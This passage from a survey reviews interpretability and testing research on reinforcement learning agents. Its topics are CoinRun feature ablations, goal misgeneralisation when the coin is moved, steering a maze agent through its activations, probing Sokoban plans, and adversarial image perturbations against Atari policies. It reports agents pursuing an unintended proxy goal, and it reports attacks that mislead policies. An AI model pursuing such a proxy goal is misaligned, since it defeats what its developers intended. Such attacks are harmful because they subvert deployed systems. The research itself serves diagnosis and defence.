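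*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates whole episodes instead of single frames. Its model learns how the environment and the agent behave from the agent's training log. It then generates several episodes from a proposed starting point and estimates how likely the agent is to fail. The method runs only the most promising starting points in the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, it found 29% more new failures than the best competing method in a parking task, 22% more with a simulated humanoid and 79% more in a driving game.

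Xu and colleagues also found that training logs can misrepresent a finished agent's weaknesses. When they reran 4,547 parking situations with the finished agent, it succeeded in 71 that the log had recorded as failures, more than half of the failures in that set. The agent had improved since the log recorded them. It failed in another 20 situations that had been recorded as successes.

Recent work in robotics again uses generated images, and adds physical checks. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) edited camera images to add unfamiliar or hazardous objects, then used a video model to predict what a robot would do. In one generated video, a policy told to pick up a pink brush reached for a more familiar object, a banana. The team recreated some of the hazardous scenes with real objects and saw the unsafe behaviour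 there too. These policies learned from human demonstrations, not from rewards, so for reinforcement learning the study is only an example of how to confirm a weakness found in a generated scene.

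## The released CoinRun agent: features, failures and a moved coin

Generated game states show how an agent rates a situation, but not how its network arrives at the rating. In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton tried to trace this process in an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. The team trained its own agent and published the weights, along with those of edited versions, agents trained on different numbers of levels, and agents for all 16 Procgen games. Other researchers could therefore test the same policy, and some found that the agent ran past the coin when they moved it.

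*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level at random. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with enemies, saws and chasms in between. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only reward.

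Hilton's team trained its agent with PPO for about two billion steps. The network receives one 64 by 64 pixel colour image at a time and has no memory. Two small grey squares in the top left corner indicate the character's speed, which a single frame could not otherwise show. The network outputs a probability for each of nine actions and an estimate of the value function. Because the coin is the only reward, that estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

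### Dividing the value among hidden units

Most of the maps described so far assign importance to pixels. Hilton's team assigned it to the activations of a hidden layer, using integrated gradients. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for an image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the value is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The method scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual size and adds up the gradients along the way:

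$$\text{attribution} = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The parts sum to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the value the network outputs for this image and the value it would output if every activation in the layer were zero.

Suppose a layer has a coin unit with activation $a_1 = 2$ and a buzzsaw unit with activation $a_2 = 1$, and the rest of the network computes the value $F = 0.90 + 0.05\min(1, a_1) - 0.10\,a_2 = 0.85$. As with the two-pixel policy, the ordinary gradient for the coin unit is zero, because the coin term stops increasing once $a_1$ reaches 1. Integrated gradients assign +0.05 to the coin unit and −0.10 to the buzzsaw unit. These sum to −0.05, the difference between 0.85 and the baseline value of 0.90. Many other ways of dividing −0.05 between the units would also give the correct total, so a correct total does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

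The team applied the method to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where it found the most readable features. This layer has 32 channels, each of which produces a grid of activations. For a few thousand frames, the researchers calculated the attribution of every channel at every position and stacked the results into a matrix $M$, with one column per channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates $M$ as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

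$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a weighted group of channels, which the researchers treated as one feature. $W$ gives how strongly each feature contributes at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most of the resulting features consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the factorisation did little grouping and mainly picked out the channels that mattered to the value.

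The researchers named the features by looking at the patches of real game frames that activated each one most. Images optimised from random noise, which had given mixed results for the Atari agents, showed only clouds of colour here. The patches suggested a coin feature, a buzzsaw feature, one for enemies moving left, and one for anything moving right, including the agent itself. An interactive display then highlighted these features in colour on the screen during play, using separate pictures for those that raised the value and those that lowered it. These effects did not always make sense. In one frame, for example, the buzzsaw feature raised the value at one position and lowered it at the position next to it.

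Hilton has since developed an attribution method that does not depend on how a network divides information among its channels. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses it to show that a network trained on Montezuma's Revenge is sensitive to keys, doors and skulls.

### Failures and false sightings

The agent failed about one level in 200. Hilton's team stepped through several of these failures with the display and could usually explain them. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far right, and the saw came back into view too late to avoid. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. In a third, the platform where the agent was about to land dropped below the screen, and the agent did not move far enough to reach it.

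Two of these failures involve an object that had left the agent's view, and a network without memory can't keep track of such an object. The researchers chose the examples by hand and did not replay them with the hidden object visible, so the examples don't show how many failures have this cause. Someone watching only the video could have noticed that the buzzsaw was hidden, but the display also shows that the network's response to the saw disappeared along with it.

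The researchers also looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. One search led to a frame in which the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The coin feature had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In another frame, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent, a grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but most of the effect came from the agent.

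Both errors were in the value function and were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. Nobody watching an ordinary recording would have noticed them. The explanations are convincing because the feature, its position and the sudden change are all consistent. However, the team could have tested them directly by erasing the yellow-brown shape and checking that the value stayed at 95%.

### Removing a feature from the weights

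The strongest evidence for the features comes from an intervention on the network. If $v$ is the direction in the 32 channels that corresponds to buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes that direction from any set of activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Hilton's team built $P$ into the weights of the next layer. Because each feature was nearly a single channel, this is almost the same as disconnecting that channel. The researchers then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with:

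| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made fatal collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left other kinds of failure almost unchanged. The edit would have had no effect if the channel had been active near buzzsaws without influencing the agent's moves, and the agent would also have hit more enemies if the edit had damaged the network in general. The researchers had found the feature through the value function, but collisions depend on the policy, so the same channel evidently serves both.

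The last row of the table shows that the feature is only part of the explanation. The unedited agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels when buzzsaws were invisible, so the edit produced only about 39% of the increase caused by complete blindness. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display missed. The team repeated the edit to try to find them, but could not get much beyond 50% blindness without harming other abilities. An auditor who relied on the display could therefore identify a real cause of the agent's behaviour and still miss about half of what the network uses.

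The edit for left-moving enemies was less selective, since collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can change direction, which may explain some of this increase. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft by other researchers, describes a similar edit to a CoinRun agent with memory. They replaced the agent's response to buzzsaws with its response to boxes, which are safe to land on, and the agent jumped onto buzzsaws more often, but they give no figures.

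### More levels and more readable features

The team found readable features only in agents trained on many game levels. An agent trained on 100 levels had a value function that rose smoothly throughout each one, as if the agent had memorised how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that readable features tend to develop at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training situations vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the readable features detected objects. But the game has only a few images for each object, and the features in the network's lowest layers looked like memorised colour patterns.

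To test the idea, the team trained two agents for each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers independently judged eight features per agent, without being told the number of levels. The averages of the published figures are:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
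| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements were noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. Hilton's team admitted that the judges could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value function. The team also stopped the scoring once the trend seemed clear, which could bias the result, and considered the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also can't separate diversity from skill on new levels, because the two rose together.

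Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison. The closest later evidence comes from *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. The thesis used a similar five-layer network for Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects coloured keys and then a gem. Although the agent trained on unlimited random levels, the network mostly used the same channels for all the objects, and these channels responded to different objects with different strengths.

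Diverse levels therefore don't always lead to the neat features found in CoinRun. But this result doesn't directly test the hypothesis, for two reasons. The agent always has to collect the keys in the same order, and the small network couldn't learn the game from the usual few hundred levels, so there was no successful agent with less varied training for comparison.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun varies almost everything about a level except where the coin is. An agent that learns to reach the coin and one that learns to run right therefore earn the same reward on every training level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished the two by placing the coin at random.

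They trained their own agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and published the code, but their paper lists no weights. The agents reliably reached the coin on ordinary levels. On the altered levels, they still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. Changing the environment exposed this weakness, which was visible in the agents' behaviour without any picture of the network.

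This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under distribution shift but pursues something other than the intended goal. An agent that starts falling into chasms has a different problem, a loss of capability. To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the game:

$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

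The definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities of the agent's path. The first is the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards with weights $\eta(R)$. The second is its probability if the policy is a simple device $d$, a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is directly ahead. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is higher than the second.

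They tried this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. For a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, $-\log p$ was 14.1 if the agent was pursuing a goal and 30 if it was a simple device, so the path was about eight million times as likely under the first explanation. For a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the simple device. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger games, so the case for CoinRun is based on behaviour.

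In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with ten independently trained agents, a different algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents also ran to the end of the level. The randomly selected recordings in *coinrun videos* show them dodging monsters on the way, then staying at the end until time runs out. The habit is therefore not limited to one agent, algorithm or network design.

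### How much the coin matters

Even an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A program that only moves right, sometimes jumping at random, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better because it was good at avoiding monsters. In one example, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

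The best way to test whether the coin attracts an agent is to compare its behavior when it can and cannot see the coin. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the average reward barely changed. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than a comparison with an unseen coin would predict. The coin may therefore attract some agents slightly, but far less than the end of the level does.

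Langosco and colleagues then checked whether the same preference appeared in the value function. They compared its average output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also drew gradient maps, which highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. They noted that the maps alone could not rule out some influence from the coin, so the image comparison is the main evidence.

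Another change to the game showed that the policy and the value function had learned different things. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value was highest just before the agent reached the wall, so an agent that followed the value function would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to predict a reward beside a wall. The two can differ because PPO uses the value function only during training, and the policy chooses moves without it.

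Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failures by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and their agents then collected coins anywhere. The algorithms can evidently learn the intended goal when the reward distinguishes it from running right.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods that differ in how they choose levels. Where a policy did badly, the researchers also measured how well it pursued the unintended goal, a useful check for this kind of work. The policy's success at that goal suggests that it had kept its skills and was using them to pursue the unintended goal instead.

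Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary algorithm that generates two possible goals from unlabelled images of the altered levels. After a person chose the right goal, further training raised the share of coins collected to 71.70%. An agent that pursued both goals, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. Both agents did better than the standard agent but still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

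### The published display on altered levels

The group that ran the moved-coin experiments also tested the agent released by Hilton's team. Like the group's own agents, it ran to the end of the level unless it happened to hit the coin on the way. The policy with the readable coin feature therefore had the same weakness, although the group gave no count of its failures.

The group then used the published tools to look for an explanation. The display marked the coin as raising the value on ordinary levels, but generally not on the altered ones. There had been one clear feature for coins, but now several features responded to a mixture of coins, buzzsaws and coloured ground. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. In the one game for which they plotted the value at every step, it rose far more when the end wall came into view than when the coin did.

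Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the use of the display. CoinRun exists in two versions. The released agent had trained on the original, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares that show the agent's speed. The researchers had therefore changed the game version as well as the levels. The published collection includes weights for both versions, so they could have tested the two changes separately.

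The researchers had also used frames from the altered levels to find the features and calculate the attributions. The factorisation may leave out a coin feature that contributes little to the value on those levels, even if the network still detects coins. Hilton suggested finding the features on ordinary levels first and then measuring the same features on the altered ones. If the coin's contribution did fall, it could be because the early layers respond less to a coin in an unusual place or because the later layers give that response less weight.

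He also warned that the example patches show only the strongest responses, so a feature that responds slightly to coins may have coins in most of its examples. These objections weaken the explanation of what happens inside the released network, but they do not affect the main experiments, because Langosco and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on the Procgen version. The released agent could still navigate to the end, so the missing speed display does not seem to have disabled it. A stricter test of it would move the coin within the original version of the game.

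### Whether the original pictures could have revealed the problem

The original display indicated that the coin raised the value function's output on ordinary levels. This may well be correct even if the policy runs past coins. A viewer who inferred that the agent wanted the coin would have been judging the policy from evidence about the value function, and the permeable wall shows how different the two can be.

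The ordinary levels also make the inference hard to check. Hilton's team pointed out that every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. In their example, the value should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both versions give the same value on every ordinary level, and would differ only if the coin were away from the wall. An accurate attribution could distinguish them, but it would still describe only the value.

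A map of the policy would have had a similar problem. The agent is always in the centre of the screen, and the coin never appears in the left half during ordinary play. Going to the coin and going right therefore almost always require similar moves, so a map that highlights the coin when the agent is likely to move right is consistent with either goal. Ordinary frames don't show what the agent would do if it had to turn back to reach the coin.

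The published pictures contained hints of a problem. The coin feature also responded strongly to the speed display when the agent was running right at full speed, and the shape that the network misidentified as a coin was next to a wall. Both suggest that the network's representation of a coin was mixed up with the coin's usual surroundings. Someone who already suspected a problem could have investigated these hints, but they are too ambiguous to establish one.

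Hilton's team could have tested the coin feature as they tested the buzzsaw feature, by removing it. If the edited agent had still finished nearly every ordinary level, that would have shown it did not need to see the coin to reach it. But an agent that normally runs right until it sees a coin, and then heads for it, might also pass this test by running into the coin at the end of the level. Moving the coin is a more decisive test and requires no access to the network.

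Signals from inside the network were a poor warning of mistakes in later work too. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Help improved the results, but agents using methods based on their internal state asked for it only after making a mistake. An agent that runs past a coin may show no internal sign of difficulty, because it has always run to the right.

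People have a better chance of spotting such a habit in advance if they can read the whole policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree for a small grid game where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The researchers saw from the tree that the agent would not adapt to a new layout, and tests with moved goals and lava confirmed this. Training on random layouts then produced a tree that solved them. However, the agent in the first test got stuck, so it may have lost its ability to navigate rather than pursued a different goal. The game was also far simpler than CoinRun, where the policy works from thousands of pixels.

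## Maze and Sokoban agents: reading goals and plans from activations

Moving the coin showed where CoinRun agents were heading, but displaying the released network's features did not clearly explain why. Researchers have got further with two simpler kinds of agent, one that looks for cheese in a maze and one that pushes boxes onto targets. They plotted the networks' activations over the maze or board, worked out what some of them seemed to represent, and then changed those activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

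### Arrow plots of a maze policy

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks with PPO. The cheese was always in the top right square of the maze for the first network, somewhere in the top right 2 by 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the fifth network, with its trained weights unchanged. It has 3.5 million parameters and sees the whole maze in one 64 by 64 pixel image.

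When the cheese lies elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes ignores it and heads for the top right corner, which is another case of goal misgeneralisation. The changed environment exposed the weakness, and it is visible in ordinary recordings. But a recording follows only one route through the maze, so Mini and colleagues drew the whole policy at once. They placed the agent on every free square $s$ in turn, ran the network, and drew an arrow with the components

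$$x = \pi(\text{right} \mid s) - \pi(\text{left} \mid s) \qquad y = \pi(\text{up} \mid s) - \pi(\text{down} \mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of an action. If the probabilities are 0.5 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.3 for up and 0.05 for down, the arrow points 0.4 to the right and 0.25 up. Following the arrows from the start gives the agent's likely route, and the remaining arrows show what it would do on squares it rarely visits. Very short arrows are ambiguous, because an agent torn equally between left and right gets the same arrow as one that prefers to stand still.

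To look for a pattern in the agent's choices, the researchers also collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner or to the square where the routes split.

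Mini and colleagues inferred that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese matters even after accounting for walking distance, as if the agent were drawn to cheese that looks near. The evidence for this is thin, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. The researchers were also less sure of this effect than of the effect of walking distance.

### Channels that follow the cheese

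A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. When Mini and colleagues plotted these grids for the same maze with the cheese in different places, they saw that 11 channels tracked its position. In channel 55, for example, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese.

The visual match between the channels and the cheese's position may be a coincidence, or later layers may not use those channels. The researchers therefore copied the 11 channels' activations from a run on one maze into a run on another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 11% of cases when the positions matched and in 40% when they differed.

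The 11% suggests that the channels carry more than the cheese's position. So does a second comparison, averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes. Replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese's position mattered only for the channels that seemed to track it, but most of their effect in this test came from other differences between the mazes.

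### Redirecting the agent

The most striking experiment changed a single activation out of 32,768. Mini and colleagues set one point in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path to each target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

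$$P = \Big( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $a_i$ is the correct move on square $s_i$. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

If $P$ is 0.647 for a ten-step path, the agent will walk it without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time ($0.647^{10} \approx 0.013$), though it may still arrive after some detours. $P$ is therefore not a success rate. The edits raised $P$ for targets at every distance from the route to the top right corner, but targets far from that route remained hard to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese that the researchers did not find. The CoinRun team had reached a similar limit when it removed the buzzsaw feature.

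Mini and colleagues also built a "cheese vector" by taking the layer's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it, with the agent at the start in both. Subtracting this vector throughout the maze made the agent much less likely to choose the cheese at the fork. In many mazes, though not all, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there. The two edits could work together. Turner, who supervised the project, called this kind of control "limited but substantial".

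Both vectors worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent any keener on cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. The experiments show that the agent uses these channels to navigate, but they do not establish the claim that the researchers had found a representation of its goal. The results would be the same if a channel only recorded where the cheese is and later layers determined whether the agent goes there. Erasing that record would make the agent ignore the cheese, but strengthening it would not necessarily make the cheese more attractive.

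A course project on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate up, down, left or right. These channels point towards the cheese when it is in the top right 5 by 5 squares, but often point towards the corner when it is elsewhere. The agent may therefore go wrong between the layer that locates the cheese and the layer that picks a direction.

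Such tidy channels may result from having only one object to find, since the Heist agent mostly used the same channels for all its objects. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that regions of strongly negative activation in the Heist agent marked the places of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected the objects.

### Decoding a plan from a Sokoban network

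In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to think ahead. The networks in these studies use a 2019 design called DRC. It has three layers that each run three times before every move and store 32 channels of memory for each square of the board. The network has no built-in simulator or search procedure, so any planning it does must be learned.

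Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent neural network on Sokoban for two billion steps and released the weights on Hugging Face (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*). Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own for 250 million steps and don't mention a release in their main text (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). Both groups used probes to look for plans.

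A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information out of a network's activations. Bush and colleagues asked two questions about each square: from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers come from watching the rest of the game. For each answer $k$, the probe multiplies the activations $g$ at that square by a list of weights $w_k$ and adds up the products:

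$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe outputs the answer with the highest total. For example, with just two activations, $g = (2, 1)$, and the weights $(1, 0.5)$ for "right" and $(0, 1)$ for "never", the totals are 2.5 and 1, so the probe outputs "right". The real probes have 32 weights for each of five answers, 160 in all, so they have little capacity to compute a route themselves.

The project summary *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* reports that the probes had F1 scores above 0.8 for the agent's steps and above 0.86 for the boxes. Probes that received the screen instead of the activations scored about 0.2 and 0.25. This baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of one square, or of that square and its neighbours, don't show where the targets are. Still, the difference shows that the network's activations at each square contain information about the rest of the board and the agent's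 later moves.

To draw the plan, the researchers put an arrow on every square where the probe predicts a movement. The arrows usually form routes from boxes to targets, though some plans have a missing arrow or other flaws. Over the first few moves, a route can grow forwards from a box or backwards from a target. In one level, the network first planned to push a box along a short corridor, but the box would have blocked the agent's way to the square it had to push from next. The arrows soon switched to a longer route.

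A saliency map of the same frame might mark the box and the corridor, but it would not show whether the network's plan was to push the box along the corridor or to avoid doing so. Each arrow is a claim about what the network represents, and we can check it against the rest of the game. Bush and colleagues avoided saliency maps because, as Atrey and colleagues had argued, their meaning can depend on the viewer. Probing still requires judgement about which questions to ask, but its score doesn't depend on the viewer.

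### Plans that improve with time

Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the decoded plans predicted the agent's later actions steadily better. If the network had only recalled a stored response to each position, the extra time would probably not have helped.

Better plans also improved the agent's play. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps at the start raised their agent's success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it could solve only with these extra steps, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. But more steps did not always help, and there was one level that the agent failed only when it had 32 or more extra steps.

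The decoded plans also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. The researchers suspected that it was gaining time to compute. Its plans at the start of these circles were unusually bad, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at matching times in other games, and they improved faster while the agent was circling. Someone watching a video would probably put the circling down to poor training.

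They tested this without the probe. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When they trained new agents with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, those agents replaced much of their circling with waiting. Both tests supported the interpretation, though some circles are probably still accidents.

### Whether the policy uses what a probe reads

A probe can find information that the policy never uses. The network might compute the direction of a box for some other purpose, or the probe might pick up an activation that tends to accompany the plan. High accuracy does not rule this out, because the probe learned only to predict the agent's moves, not to find their cause. An auditor can test this by changing the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then checking whether the agent's moves change to match.

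Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plans in two sets of 200 levels, one testing the agent's own path and the other the path of a box. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-drawn levels. Each level had a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. To change the plan to the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. With edits to the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the agent-path levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of the box-path levels. The decoded arrows also changed, including on squares the researchers had not edited.

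Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of the levels for the agent's route and 4.1% for the boxes. The agent figure had a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five attempts, so some random edits must have worked quite often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. The box result is therefore clearer, at least in the third layer. In the first layer, box edits worked in 56.2% of levels and random ones in 31.5%.

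Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test, using standard levels that need long-term planning. They made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that would raise the probe's total for the desired direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2} \max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's list of weights for that direction. If $p = (1, 2)$, $h = (2, 0)$ and $\alpha = 12$, the total has to rise from 2 to 12, and the formula gives $h' = (4, 4)$. They also set the totals for the other directions to zero. The best-case column below counts a success if the edit could produce at least one of the alternative moves without an obvious dead end:

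| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Edit worked, average | Edit worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The objection to probes is evidently serious. The probe for the next box was right fairly often, but editing the activations it read hardly ever changed the agent's move. Only the box directions passed this test convincingly.

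However, a failed edit does not prove that the network ignores the information. The researchers changed only one square at a time, and the rest of the board still held the old plan. Very strong edits could also make the agent move at random. The level also matters. In a simple level with two equally good paths, the agent followed the path the researchers chose with the agent-direction probe. This may partly explain why Bush and colleagues had much more success with the agent's own path, although they also used a different network and a different kind of edit.

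### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that the released network holds its plan in a simpler form. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many represent a single direction. When such a channel is strongly active on a square, the agent will push a box from that square in the channel's direction. The researchers classed 59 channels as carrying the plan and 37 as having other functions or no clear meaning.

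To check this division, they erased what the channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than editing through probes, raising the success rate for the agent's direction from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation, because they also give weight to channels that only happen to vary with the plan. This description fits the agent probe, but for boxes the success rate rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%, which is within the margins of error.

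Because the plan sits in separate channels, the researchers could trace how the network's weights build it. Some weights start a route beside a box or a target, and others extend it one square at a time in both directions. Bush and colleagues had inferred this two-way search from their pictures, and the weights of this separately trained network confirmed it. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a route and erase it. When the researchers forced these activations positive in one level, the network planned a route straight through a wall.

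They also found that the agent's preference differs slightly from what its reward would suggest. The agent loses points for each step, so it should prefer short routes. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route was missing three squares instead of two. The network appears to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly. Short routes normally connect first, so this does no harm in ordinary play and doesn't show up in the score.

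A more practical weakness is that the network struggled on levels larger than the 10 by 10 ones it trained on. The researchers had to replace its final layers with a small probe before it could play on them at all. It then solved a simple zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15, but none larger. Drawings of the plan channels on another large level showed the route fading as it grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25, which supports the explanation that fading plans caused the failures. A factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on one 40 by 40 level.

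Four more networks trained from different random weights developed similar channels and similar rules for extending a route, so the finding is not limited to one trained network. It may still be limited to this design, whose memory has the same layout as the board. The original agent sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan, and the researchers do not know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

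## Small image changes and unusual opponents that defeat trained policies

Image changes too faint for a person to see can make Atari agents choose different moves. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) mapped these sensitivities in four Atari games and checked whether a common remedy removes them. Korkmaz trained the agents for the study and listed no public weights.

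*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reported that small, deliberately misleading changes to the image made policies perform worse in four Atari games, regardless of which of three algorithms had trained them. A change designed for one policy also interfered with others trained on the same game, so keeping a network's weights private does not fully protect it. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found such changes roughly ten times as effective as random noise. An agent that copes with noise, as some in the Atari Model Zoo did, may therefore still be easy to mislead.

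The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs chosen to mislead it. Korkmaz tested a version called SA-DDQN, which adds a penalty that grows when a slightly altered frame raises the Q-value of another action relative to the one the agent prefers on the real frame. The method covers changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel, or one grey level in an ordinary digital image. Korkmaz still found smaller changes that altered the agents' moves. An attacker could make these only by editing the numbers that go into the network, not by changing the picture on a screen.

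### Sensitive pixels and sensitive frequencies

Korkmaz's first kind of map blacks out one pixel at a time and records how much the agent would lose by acting on the altered frame:

$$K(i,j) = Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, a_{ij})$$

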